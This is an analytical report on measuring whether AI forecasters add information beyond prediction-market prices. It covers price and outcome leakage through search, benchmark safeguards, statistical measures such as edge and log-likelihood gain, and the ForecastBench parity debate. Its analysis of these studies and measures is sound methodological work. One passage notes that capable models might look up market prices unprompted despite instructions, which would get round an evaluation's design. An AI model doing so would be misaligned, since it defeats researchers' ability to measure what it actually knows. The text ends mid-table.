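A model can see the crowd's number most directly when a search returns the market's page. When the price is meant to be withheld, *AIA Forecaster* blocks the web domains of the largest prediction markets. In Kevin Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, the agent cannot open polymarket.com or a Manifold page that the question's own text links to. This block is meant to hide the outcome, but it also hides the price. Block lists are simple, but they miss smaller markets and sites that republish prices.

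Even with the block, an agent's other tools can give it the price. Murphy's agent can fetch up to 60 days of past prices for Polymarket and Manifold questions, so anyone testing such an agent without the price would have to switch that tool off too.

Bastani and colleagues warn that more capable models might look up relevant markets unprompted, which would blur the distinction between ForecastBench's two leaderboards. A model without search cannot do this, and Murphy notes that Gemini and Anthropic models use their built-in search only if the developer enables it. If a model can search, researchers need a log of its queries and the pages it opened, in addition to an instruction to avoid markets.

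News is harder to screen than market pages because an article may quote the odds alongside legitimate evidence. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) describes a benchmark that saves search results while questions are open and shows them to models after the questions resolve. The benchmark hides any item that displays the question's own market price, but that rule would still let through a bookmaker's odds on the same event. An article can also report the crowd's view without a number, for instance by calling a rate cut "widely expected". A screen strict enough to catch such phrases would remove much of the useful reporting.

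A sealed document set has the same weakness. *HINDCAST* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) lets models search an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments, but only those written before a chosen date. The cutoff protects strongly against leaked outcomes. But the archive's filters select for engagement and length, not content, so a post quoting Polymarket odds could stay in.

Related markets can reveal a price that researchers have hidden. Suppose they hide the price of one candidate in a four-way race. If the model finds the other three at 35%, 20% and 15%, the missing price must be about 30%. The price of a contract on Bitcoin reaching $120,000 should lie between those for $110,000 and $130,000. Blocking whole exchanges removes most of these clues, but the model can still use options, futures and sites based on them, such as the interest-rate tracker that the system in the Financial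 Times test cited.

A model may also have learned a price in training. Some questions can stay open for years, such as one in ForecastBench on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The usual safeguard is to test only models whose training data end before the forecast date, which keeps the outcome out of the training data but not earlier prices. Murphy tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a stated cut-off of January 2025, on questions from October and November 2025. If any of those markets opened in 2024, the training data could include their early prices, which are still crowd forecasts, though weaker guides than current prices.

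Finally, a model can sometimes infer from a question's wording what traders thought uncertain. If a question asks whether a team will win by more than 6.5 points, someone probably chose 6.5 because both outcomes looked about equally likely. A model can then get close to the market price by answering 50%. In *ForecastGym*, models came within 0.004 Brier points of the market on standard sports contracts, which include point spreads, and most of their shortfall came from other questions. Thresholds chosen this way may partly explain why the gap on sports contracts was so small.

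The choice of questions gives a similar hint. Tao and colleagues exclude markets priced below 10% or above 90%. A developer who knows this rule can tell a model to avoid extreme answers, which passes on some of the traders' views without revealing any price. Question writers could reduce such hints by taking thresholds from past data, but a benchmark that takes its questions from markets has little control over them.

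### How often do the safeguards fail?

Date filters alone work badly. Tao and colleagues took 60 settled questions and repeated the original searches, with and without a filter that kept only pages published before the forecast date. A judging model that knew the outcomes then checked whether the search results revealed them. Gemini 3.8 Flash also made forecasts from the filtered results.

| Search service | Questions with outcome revealed, no filter | Questions with outcome revealed, date filter | Gemini's Brier score, date filter |
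|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

Gemini scored 0.224 with the Tavily results saved while the questions were open, so the better score of 0.080 reflects leaked answers rather than good forecasting. The judge still flagged 10% of the questions in the set with saved results, mostly because of facts that were already public or the judge's own mistakes.

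The filters fail because web pages have unreliable dates. Only 36.8% of the documents Tao and colleagues collected had a date. A match preview can also keep its original date after the website replaces the text with the final score.

A second model that reads each result can catch most of these leaks. In Murphy's audit of 2,272 search results, about 15% contained information from after the forecast date even though the search engine had filtered by date. A screening model removed 320 of these 341 results, so 1.5% of the results that the agent saw still contained leaks. But it also removed 577 (30%) of the harmless results. These counts rely on another model's classifications, which Murphy did not check by hand.

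The leak rate was 1.5% per result, but a model reads many results for each question. At least one leak got through on 14 of the 76 questions (18%) for which the agent searched the web. The rate per question is more informative than the rate per result, because one article that gives the answer is enough to spoil a forecast.

*AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. A manual check of 502 search records found leaks in 9 (about 2%) of the 421 that the judging model had passed as clean, so the 1.65% estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

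All these rates are for leaks of outcomes or other later information, and there seems to be no comparable rate for leaked prices. If a benchmark saves its search results, researchers could easily measure this rate by counting the questions with at least one result that states the market's price, a related price or a bookmaker's odds.

### Tests that withhold the price and tests that supply it

Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, tested its Foresight-32B on 251 live Polymarket questions. The questions were due to resolve within a month, had at least $1,000 in trading volume and were priced between 5% and 95%. The models made all their forecasts on 25 July 2025, without seeing the price. Foresight-32B had the best Brier score of the models tested, 0.199, but the market did better, at 0.170. Qwen3-32B, the model Foresight-32B was built from, scored 0.253.

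This is a vendor's test of its own product, and its post does not mention removing quoted odds from the models' news. But the design has clear strengths, because nobody could know the outcomes on 25 July and the price range excluded questions that traders considered nearly settled. The company also reports that the market beat its model, which makes the result more believable.

Foresight-32B looks much closer to the market when it has the price. According to Murphy, its ForecastBench entry included the crowd forecast in the prompt. On 100 market questions from November 2025, it scored 81.0 on the Brier Index, and submitting the crowd forecast unchanged would have scored 81.6. The gap is about 0.002 in Brier score, compared with 0.029 in Lightning Rod's test. The ForecastBench questions were much easier, which accounts for some of the difference.

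Tao and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same questions with and without the market price. Without it, the model trailed the market by 0.028 Brier points. In a trading version that displayed the market's quotes, the model disagreed with the market about half as much and trailed it by 0.010 points. That version also asked the model to buy and sell, so the price may not explain the whole improvement.

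### What a model loses without search

Denying a model search is the surest way to keep it from finding the price, but this also removes the evidence it needs to forecast well. In *ForecastGym*, the four main models scored between 0.258 and 0.300 without search results, all worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. With saved search results, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244.

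*AIA Forecaster* reports a larger loss in a live test on 64 markets, again with the price withheld. The system scored 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without it. A score that far above 0.25 means many forecasts were confident and wrong, perhaps because the model relied on outdated knowledge.

In another experiment, on ForecastBench market questions that had already resolved, the developers varied search and the price separately.

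| | Price withheld | Price supplied |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

Giving the price to a model without search improved its forecasts about 42% as much as giving it search did. This makes sense if traders read the same news, since the price then reflects some of what a search would find. A model without search therefore has more reason to rely on a price, so its behaviour may not show how a system with search would behave. Leaked outcomes could have inflated the benefit of search in this experiment, but not in the live one.

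Search does not always improve forecasts, even when the evidence comes from before the event. Ye and colleagues tested nine models on 216 Polymarket questions, and access to the Reddit archive improved the Brier scores of eight. But it made forecasts worse on entertainment questions, most of which asked whether a song would reach number one. Models without the archive usually predicted no and were right. With it, they found fans' enthusiasm and treated it as evidence for yes, so they followed a crowd's opinion even though they were not shown a price.

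Ye and colleagues may also have overestimated the overall benefit. They chose questions with the help of a model that knew the outcomes and scored how strongly Reddit posts supported the side that won, which could have favoured questions on which reading Reddit helps.

Saved evidence is a reasonable compromise because researchers can show a model the same articles with and without the price, but the model cannot search for more information based on what it reads. When Tao and colleagues examined cases in which models did much worse than the market, a judging model attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information missing from the evidence as to misreading. Some of that information was in another search service's results. A model with its own search might have found it, but might also have found the price.

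### When the crowd's forecasts are the training target

Developers can pass on a crowd's judgement without putting a price in the prompt, by training a model or tuning its instructions to match crowd forecasts. Crowd forecasts are useful targets because they are available before questions resolve and are much less noisy than outcomes. If an event has a 60% chance, its outcome, scored as 0 or 1, typically differs from that chance by 49 percentage points, whereas a good crowd might be off by 5.

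Metaculus tuned a prompt for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to bring the model's forecasts closer to the community prediction. The tuned prompt beat the original on that measure, but on live questions in autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points a question, compared with 4.71 for the original (higher is better). Each prompt was scored on about 350 questions, and some of the gap could be chance. Metaculus suggests several explanations that it has not tested, including outdated community predictions and tuning questions unlike the live ones.

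An earlier system used crowd forecasts to select its training examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning, each ending in a forecast, on questions whose outcomes they knew. They kept an example only if its forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's forecast and was within 15 percentage points of it. Only 13,253 examples, or 18%, met both conditions. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's and trained the model to give that average.

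These rules tie the model closely to the crowd, even though they select forecasts that beat it. With a simple average, no training target can be more than 7.5 points from the crowd forecast. Suppose the crowd says 60% on many similar questions, and the model says 70% half the time and 50% the other half. When the event happens, only the 70% forecasts beat the crowd, and averaging them with the crowd's 60% gives targets of 65%. When it doesn't happen, only the 50% forecasts beat the crowd, and the targets are 55%. If the crowd is right and 60% of the events happen, the average target is 0.6 × 65 + 0.4 × 55 = 61%. A model that cannot tell these questions apart therefore learns to give almost the same forecast as the crowd.

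Halawi and colleagues had a good reason to keep the selected forecasts within 15 points of the crowd's. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sensible, so selecting forecasts that beat the crowd favours lucky forecasts as well as sound ones. Without the limit, a reckless forecast of 99% would be selected whenever the event happened, and the model would learn to be overconfident.

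Training of this kind cannot give a model today's price on a new question, because that price depends on news the model has not seen. The model can still learn the crowd's habits, such as which base rates to use and how much weight to give an official announcement, and it can learn the crowd's mistakes. If traders price a certain kind of long shot at 5% when such events happen 2% of the time, the model will tend to answer 5%, even with the price withheld and every market site blocked.

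A model trained to forecast close to the crowd could easily pass for an independent forecaster. If it answers 58% without the price and 59% after seeing a price of 60%, the small change could be mistaken for confidence in its own analysis, when the training had already brought its first answer close to the price. Comparing it with the same model before that training, on new questions and with the price withheld from both, would show how much of the resemblance came from the training.

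## How is added value over the price measured once questions resolve?

Once a question resolves, researchers can check whether the forecast was useful to someone who already had the price. They can measure this in several ways, which can give opposite results for the same forecaster.

### Edge

The edge is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's on the same questions:

edge = average of [(price − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²].

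Suppose the price is 60%, a forecaster says 70%, and the true probability is 70%. If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.16 for the price and 0.09 for the forecaster, an edge of +0.07 for the forecaster. If it doesn't happen, the price gets 0.36 and the forecaster 0.49, an edge of −0.13. The forecaster's expected edge is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = +0.01.

This forecaster is exactly right and the market is 10 points off, but it takes a lot of questions to find that out. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a preprint about a benchmark they built, derive the variance of the edge on a single question. If q is the true probability, it is

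4q(1 − q)(forecast − price)².

In the example this is 0.0084, so the edge has a standard deviation of about 0.09, nine times its expected value. For an 80% chance of detecting the edge with a two-sided test at the 5% level, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0084 / 0.01² ≈ 660

independent questions of this kind. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors the average edge must exceed to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that raises the chance of success to 80%. A one-sided test, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use, needs about 520. With only 57 questions, the number on which ForecastBench can so far score the superforecasters against the market, the two-sided test would detect this edge about 13% of the time.

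Smaller disagreements take many more questions to test. If the price were 65% instead of 60%, the forecaster would need about 2,600 questions, four times as many, to show that 70% was right.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give the number of predictions needed to detect edges of various sizes, but they assume a 15-point disagreement with the price throughout, which makes large edges look too easy to detect. By their formula, 14 predictions are enough for an edge of 0.10. But a forecaster who departs from the price by 15 points can average 0.10 only if the price is wrong by about 41 points, an extraordinary error for a busy market. Their figure of about 350 predictions for an edge of 0.02 is more realistic. They also simulated three agents whose forecasts drew on the true probabilities instead of the price. After 350 predictions, the agents' edges were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was statistically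 distinguishable from zero.

### Why ranking by edge changes nothing

If everyone answers the same questions, ranking forecasters by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, because the price's average score is the same for everyone. The edge ranking therefore gives no extra credit for knowing more than the market. Suppose the price scores 0.08 and three forecasters score 0.07, 0.09 and 0.12. Their edges are +0.01, −0.01 and −0.04, which puts them in the same order. Vaticinus Research compared the two rankings on 25 ForecastBench rounds and found them identical every time.

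A forecaster who copies the price has an edge of zero and would rank first on any leaderboard where everyone else does worse than the price. In the July 2024 round, 14 of the 15 highest-ranked combinations of model and prompt had received the price. For each individual forecaster, the sign of the edge still shows whether the forecasts were more accurate than the price.

Edge and Brier score can rank forecasters differently when they answer different questions. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.05 on easy questions where the price scores 0.04, and another scores 0.19 on hard questions where the price scores 0.20. The first has the better Brier score, but the second has the better edge. Bastani and colleagues describe a difficulty adjustment meant to make such comparisons fair. For market questions on the tournament board, the adjusted score is the negative of the edge over the due-date price.

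The adjustment is fair only if a forecaster's edge doesn't depend on the kind of question, but Dominus found that it does. The average forecaster did worst relative to the market when the price was near 0% or 100%, and best when it was near 50%. The difference was 0.035, though it fell to 0.013 among entries that the market did not clearly beat. An average forecaster who got many questions priced near 50% would therefore look better than one who got many priced near 0% or 100%.

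### The copier line

ForecastBench does not publish edges. It adds the average difficulty of its market questions back to each adjusted score and converts the result to the Brier Index:

index = 100 × (1 − √(C − edge)),

where C is the mean Brier score of the due-date price. Dominus calculated C as 0.076935 on 11 August 2026. Someone who submits the due-date price has an edge of zero and therefore scores

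100 × (1 − √0.076935) = 72.26.

The older price in the question file has a Brier score worse by 0.0076 (0.007594 before rounding). Submitting that price unchanged gives

100 × (1 − √(0.076935 + 0.007594)) = 70.93.

Dominus calls these scores copier lines. An entry that scores below 70.93 would have scored higher by submitting the number it was given. An entry that scores between the two lines did better than copying that number, but possibly only because it used a newer price.

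The lines move as questions resolve. The due-date line was 76.31 in April 2026 and later fell because the resolved questions became harder for the market. The superforecasters' published index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 over the same months, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their edge hadn't changed. Their lead over the line also shrank, from 3.99 points to 3.34, because the index is not a linear function of the Brier score. An index is therefore comparable only with the copier line for the same date, and comparisons over time should use the edge.

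The copier line also assumes a typical mix of questions. If an entry answered an unusual mix, researchers should calculate what the price would have scored on those same questions.

### When a less accurate forecast still helps

A forecast can score below the copier line and still be useful to someone who has the price. Suppose the market prices every event in a group at 60%, but half of the events have a 70% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. Traders cannot tell the two halves apart. A model can, but it overreacts, answering 90% for the more likely events and 30% for the others.

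The model's expected Brier score is 0.27 and the price's is 0.24, so the model's edge is −0.03. But a blend of one-third model and two-thirds price gives the true probabilities, 70% and 50%, and has an expected score of 0.23.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov explain such cases by splitting the edge into discrimination and calibration, using a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The overreacting model gains 0.01 on discrimination and loses 0.04 on calibration. A user can correct the calibration by shrinking the forecasts towards the price, but no adjustment to a price that is always 60% would separate likely events from unlikely ones.

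There is a simple test for whether a less accurate forecast can improve on the price. If a blend gives the forecast a weight of w, its Brier score is

(1 − w) × price's score + w × forecast's score − w(1 − w) × D,

where D is the average squared distance between forecast and price. Some blend beats the price whenever the forecast's score is worse by less than D. In the example the model is worse by 0.03 and D is 0.09. If its departures from the price had been pure noise, it would have been worse by the full 0.09 on average, and any weight on it would have made the blend worse.

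The best weight on the forecast is ½ − (forecast's score − price's score) / 2D, where D is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the price. Here it is one-third. *AIA Forecaster* reports almost the same weight for its system on liquid markets, where the system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. Together, the weight and scores imply that the system and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The formula then gives the blend a score of 0.106, which matches the reported result.

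### Regressing outcomes on price and forecast

Researchers can estimate the weights from resolved questions with a combination regression, which finds the mixture of price and forecast that best predicts the outcomes. *AIA Forecaster* requires both weights to be at least zero and to add up to one, so each is a share of the mixture. A mixture can look better than it is when it is scored on the same questions used to estimate its weights, so the paper leaves out one question at a time, estimates the weights from the rest, and scores the mixture on the omitted question.

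Vaticinus Research uses log-odds instead:

log-odds of yes = a + b × log-odds of price + c × log-odds of forecast.

If the price already reflects everything the forecaster knows and is well calibrated, b is 1 and c is 0. If the traders and the forecaster started from 50% and have entirely separate evidence, the correct way to combine their forecasts is to multiply the odds, which means adding the log-odds, so b and c are both 1. If the forecaster has seen the price and combined it correctly with its own evidence, its forecast already includes the price's information, so b is 0 and c is 1.

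The weights become unreliable when the forecast stays close to the price. If the two were always identical, weights of 1 and 0 would give the same predictions as 0 and 1, or −2 and 3, and there would be no way to choose between these pairs from the outcomes. When the two are merely similar, how the weight is split between them depends largely on a few unusual questions. The variance inflation factor measures how much larger the variance of each weight is than it would be if the log-odds of price and forecast were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.994, the variance is 84 times as large and the standard error nine times as large.

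A lower weight on the forecast is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost information. Vaticinus Research compared the same models with and without the price in their prompts. With the price, the median weight on the forecast was 0.19 lower, but what the models added to the price hardly changed.

Even without much copying, the estimates can be very uncertain. The weight of about a third that *AIA Forecaster* reports on liquid markets has a 95% interval of 0.12 to 0.47. On ForecastBench's market questions, the weight is 0.87, with an interval of 0.42 to 1.00. The weight describes a forecaster on a particular set of markets and shouldn't be assumed to hold on another set.

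### The gain in log-likelihood

The instability affects how the regression divides credit between price and forecast, but it doesn't much affect how well the two predict the outcomes together. Vaticinus Research therefore fits one model with the price alone and another with both price and forecast, and measures how much the second improves the fit:

gain = [log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price alone] / N,

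where N is the number of questions. The log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to what actually happened. The unit of the gain is the nat. For the overreacting model the expected gain is 0.021 nats per question, meaning that adding its forecasts raises the probability given to the actual outcomes by about 2% on average. Roughly 190 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

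A worthless forecast also appears to improve the fit, because a regression with an extra variable can always find some accidental pattern in the data it was fitted to. If the forecast adds nothing, twice the total improvement follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a mean of 1. The average gain per question is then 1/(2N), and Vaticinus Research subtracts this amount:

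corrected gain = gain − 1/(2N).

The correction is 0.002 nats for 250 questions and 0.018 nats for 28. The larger correction is nearly the size of the overreacting model's real gain. Without the correction, forecasters who answered few questions would seem to know more than those who answered many.

The correction removes only the average effect of chance, so a worthless forecast still has a positive corrected gain about 32% of the time. The formula is also an approximation that may be poor for very small samples. Cross-fitting needs no correction. The researcher fits the two models on half of the questions, compares them on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This method requires enough questions to fit a regression on half of them, and no single superforecaster in the 2024 survey had answered that many.

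The gain is too noisy to rank individual forecasters. Vaticinus Research split each round's questions randomly in half and ranked the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.87 when models were ranked by Brier score, 0.22 when ranked by the regression weight on the forecast, and 0.09 when ranked by the gain. Vaticinus Research therefore uses the gain only for large groups of forecasts.

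The gain gives no credit for a correction that applies equally to every price. If the price is always 60%, the forecaster always says 70%, and 70% is right, the edge is +0.01 but the gain is zero, because the model fitted to the price alone already predicts 70%. The gain is also zero if a forecaster has useful evidence but submits the price anyway. To find out what that forecaster could add, researchers need forecasts it makes without seeing the price.

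### Trading profit

A forecaster that knows more than the market should be able to make money there. Suppose it buys one contract at 0.60 when its own estimate is higher and sells one when its estimate is lower. The table applies this rule and the other measures to four invented forecasters, using the events from the earlier example. Every event is priced at 60%, but half have a true chance of 70% and half have a true chance of 50%.

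| Forecaster | Answers for the 70% events and the 50% events | Edge | Best weight in a blend | Gain (nats) | Profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 60% and 60% | 0 | Undefined | 0 | No trades |
| Is exactly right | 70% and 50% | +0.01 | 1 | 0.021 | +0.10 |
| Overreacts | 90% and 30% | −0.03 | ⅓ | 0.021 | +0.10 |
| Moves the wrong way | 50% and 70% | −0.03 | −1 | 0.021 | −0.10 |

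With a fixed stake, the overreacting forecaster makes as much money as the one that is exactly right, because a forecast affects the profit on a contract only by which side of the price it falls on. A profitable record at fixed stakes therefore does not show that the stated probabilities are accurate.

The forecaster that moves the wrong way has the same gain as the exactly right one, because the regression gives it a negative weight, which reverses its answers. Those answers do contain information, since anyone who knew they moved the wrong way could reverse them too. But few users would want such a forecaster, so researchers should check the sign of the weight before they count a gain as a success. They should also report the Brier score, because the gain does not penalise overconfidence either.

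Profit and edge are more closely related if the trader stakes more when the disagreement is larger. With its sign reversed, the earlier formula for how much worse a model scores than the price becomes

edge = 2 × (forecast − price)(outcome − price) − (forecast − price)².

The product (forecast − price)(outcome − price) is the profit of a trader who buys (forecast − price) contracts at the market price. In the example with a price of 60% and a forecast of 70%, she buys a tenth of a contract and makes 0.04 if the event happens. Doubling that profit and subtracting the 0.01 penalty for distance from the price gives the edge of 0.07. The overreacting forecaster makes a profit of 0.03 per question but has a distance penalty of 0.09, so the edge is 2 × 0.03 − 0.09 = −0.03.

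Real profit also depends on fees, the gap between buying and selling prices, how much a trader can buy before the price moves, and when she sells. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which six models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged 1.1%. The models' knowledge of the world is unlikely to have differed that much between the two exchanges. But profit is a better test of whether a disagreement with the price is large enough to act on, because fees may erase an edge of 0.01.

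### Related questions

The figure of 660 questions assumes that outcomes are independent. But a single surge in Bitcoin's price, for example, can settle the contracts for $110,000, $120,000 and $130,000 together. If questions come in groups of five and the edges within a group correlate at 0.5, the number of questions needed triples to about 1,980.

Counting forecasts instead of questions makes the same mistake. The 23 superforecasters in Vaticinus Research's analysis made more than 700 forecasts on market questions, but these covered only 56 different questions, and one surprising outcome affects the scores of everyone who answered that question.

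Researchers often use the bootstrap to calculate an interval for the edge. They draw a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average edge. Dominus did this 2,000 times for each entry. Drawing questions one by one treats them as independent, so the interval is too narrow when they are related. Drawing whole groups of related questions corrects this, though someone has to decide which questions belong together.

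### Many tests at once

Dominus tested 527 forecasters. If all of them were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would still appear to beat it, because a 95% interval would lie wholly above zero by chance 2.5% of the time. Most were clearly worse than the market, so Dominus estimates that about two would appear to beat it by luck.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the results a researcher accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 527. To pass on its own, the best forecaster would need a p-value below 0.0001. Dominus's 2,000 draws cannot produce a p-value below 0.0005, so no forecaster could have passed on its own, however good it was. But no entry came near 0.0005, so more draws would probably not have changed the result.

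Researchers don't need the correction for a forecaster they chose before looking at the data. Dominus reports uncorrected results for Cassi AI's entry and the superforecaster median because others had already singled them out. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, because FRI highlighted Cassi's entry in July 2026 for ranking above the superforecasters on market questions, and many of the same outcomes must have counted again in the August test. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after FRI's post.

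### Which price to compare with

A forecaster can gain an edge over an old price from newer information alone. Copying the due-date price gives an edge of 0.0076 over the price in ForecastBench's question file, almost as much as the 0.01 that the forecaster in the first example earned by being exactly right. The older price is the right reference for measuring whether a model improved on what it was shown. To measure whether the model was more accurate than the market when it answered, the forecast should be compared with the due-date price, taken as close as possible to the moment of the forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use the midpoint between Polymarket's buying and selling prices at the deadline.

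*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* shows how much the reference matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.186 on 1,502 Polymarket questions, which is 0.064 better than answering 50% every time but only 0.030 better than the paper's own reference, always answering with the share of those questions that resolved to yes. Beating that reference shows that the model learned something from the questions' wording, but the paper does not compare the model with market prices, so its results don't show whether the model adds information to the price. Researchers should choose the reference before they see the outcomes, so that they can't pick the one that makes their system look best.

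Prices may have predictable errors. In many betting markets, long shots cost more than they should. A forecaster who slightly lowers the probability of every long shot would then gain an edge without knowing anything about the events. Vaticinus Research adjusted the prices from one round using the pattern of errors on other questions. This improved the prices' Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047, an edge of 0.009. The price-only model in the log-likelihood comparison already corrects some of these errors, but not those that follow a more complicated pattern. Vaticinus Research tried to remove the rest by measuring the gain over adjusted prices, but there were so few questions that the adjustment added noise, and models that had shown almost no gain appeared to gain 0.05 nats.

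## What have resolved questions shown about added value?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reported that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. Cassi AI's system led the tournament leaderboard. That system and one anonymous entry ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, which FRI said no AI system had done before.

FRI tested whether each leading AI system was as accurate as the superforecasters. If they were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time for Cassi's system, and 14% to 16% of the time for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. These probabilities are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't prove it. FRI wrote that the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the results fit equal accuracy better than the claim that the AI systems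 were more accurate.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied the same month. It mainly objected that FRI had compared AI systems, which keep improving, with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating.

The superforecasters and the AI systems also never answered the same questions. ForecastBench compares the superforecasters' edge over the market price in 2024 with a system's edge over the price in later rounds. This is fair only if the price was equally hard to beat throughout. Prediction markets grew greatly in those two years, which probably made prices more accurate and put the newer AI systems at a disadvantage. On the other hand, a human panel in 2026 could use AI, so the 2024 results may understate how well a panel would do now. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of outside research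 and the forecasting website Metaculus's own tournaments, cites an experiment with 991 people in which a GPT-4 Turbo assistant made forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement about novel events. It points out that a sports or climate database settles two of FRI's examples, whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This objection is stronger for the temperature question, since past readings provide most of what a forecaster needs, whereas a sports database is not much help in predicting the answer to the Messi question.

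The complaint that models copy market prices is harder to answer. FRI reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts stayed very close to the prices in its prompts, but FRI did not discuss in its July post whether the new leaders' forecasts do the same.

A new superforecaster round could settle the argument about the baseline. FRI planned one for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December, and ForecastBench's human baseline is still the July 2024 survey. According to a November post on Astral Codex Ten, whose author had talked to people at FRI, AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions such as ForecastBench's.

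### How can a system match superforecasters without beating the price?

In August, Dominus tested whether any of 527 forecasters, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, had been more accurate than the market price. After correction for multiple tests, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price and none was significantly more accurate. The results for the other 85 were inconclusive.

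Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest to beating the price.

| Forecaster | Edge over the due-date price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | +0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |
| Superforecaster median | +0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |

Both intervals lie above zero, but luck alone would put about two of the 527 forecasters in that position.

By the same numbers, Cassi's edge is 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters'. The two answered different questions, so their errors should be roughly independent, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.020 to +0.029. The finding of statistical parity means only that these data are not enough to determine which of them is better.

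Parity in this sense is a lenient standard when there are few questions. An entry only as accurate as the market would trail the superforecasters by 0.0173, but if its score were as uncertain as Cassi's, it too would be statistically indistinguishable from them.

Showing that a forecaster beat the market price is much harder when 527 forecasters are tested at once, because the test must be corrected for the number of comparisons. To pass the corrected test on its own, Cassi's system would have needed a Brier score about 0.033 lower than the market's. The due-date price has an average Brier score of 0.077, so the system would have had to remove more than 40% of the market's error. Much of that error comes from events that were truly uncertain, and no forecaster can remove it. The absence of proven winners is therefore weak evidence that nobody beats the market.

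FRI's parity claim is also based on the overall score, half of which comes from dataset questions, which have no market price. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. A system can therefore reach overall parity without adding any information beyond the market price on market questions.

Dominus's figure of 442 draws on all of FRI's processed forecast files since 2024, so the 527 include many old models and probably some runs that were never given the price. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the more accurate due-date price. On the tournament leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored above 70.93, the score for copying the shown price, and 34 scored above 72.26, the score for copying the due-date price. Some of those 34 may be better than the market, though a few would also score that high by luck.

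### What did 25 rounds of forecasts add to the price?

Vaticinus Research measured added information in nats per question for 370,972 forecasts from FRI's standard runs of language models. The forecasts came from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026, and the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

The models added about 0.001 nats on average, which means that adding a model's forecast to the market price would raise the probability given to the actual outcomes by only about 0.1%. Superforecasters added about 0.09 nats in the July 2024 round, which would raise it by about 9%.

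Most of the value the models appeared to add was due to chance. Correcting for chance reduced their average added value from 0.0046 to 0.0012 nats, while the superforecasters' average fell only from 0.109 to 0.091 nats.

On the same 56 questions, the superforecasters added 0.084 nats and the models −0.003, so easier questions don't fully explain the superforecasters' lead. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 0.004 to 0.177, because all the forecasts depend on the same 56 outcomes. Vaticinus Research also describes the human contribution as about 75 times the models', but that ratio means little because the models' figure in it, 0.0012, is so close to zero that an estimate of 0.0024 would halve the ratio.

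Newer models did no better than older ones. The average contribution fell by about 0.004 nats a year, and models released in 2026 averaged −0.0024 nats. A real decline is unlikely, because a forecast can't contain negative information. The latest rounds have only 40 to 100 resolved market questions each, so noise or an imperfect correction probably explains the negative average.

Including the market price in the prompt did not help by this measure. In the 46 matched pairs from July 2024, the models added 0.0008 nats without the price and 0.0028 with it, before any correction. Chance alone would produce about 0.002 nats on that many questions.

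The most accurate models did not contribute the most. Grok-beta and o3, which had the best Brier scores over all the rounds, contributed 0.004 and −0.001 nats respectively. The largest contribution, 0.013 nats, came from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. Because this is the highest of many noisy estimates, it probably overstates the model's true contribution.

The preprint is not peer reviewed, and a finding that ordinary models add little could help Vaticinus Research sell its own forecasting systems. More seriously, the preprint's title says that frontier models add almost nothing to the price, but most of the models tested could not use a search engine.

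Outside teams' entries, many of which do search, added 0.0040 nats on average. The difference from the standard runs is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the average falls to almost zero without the best round. Vaticinus Research suggests that research adds information where larger models do not, but sensibly presents this only as a hypothesis.

### How much did the superforecasters beat the market by?

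Both analyses find that the superforecaster median beat the market in July 2024, but by very different margins.

| Analysis | Resolved questions | Price's Brier score | Superforecaster median's Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
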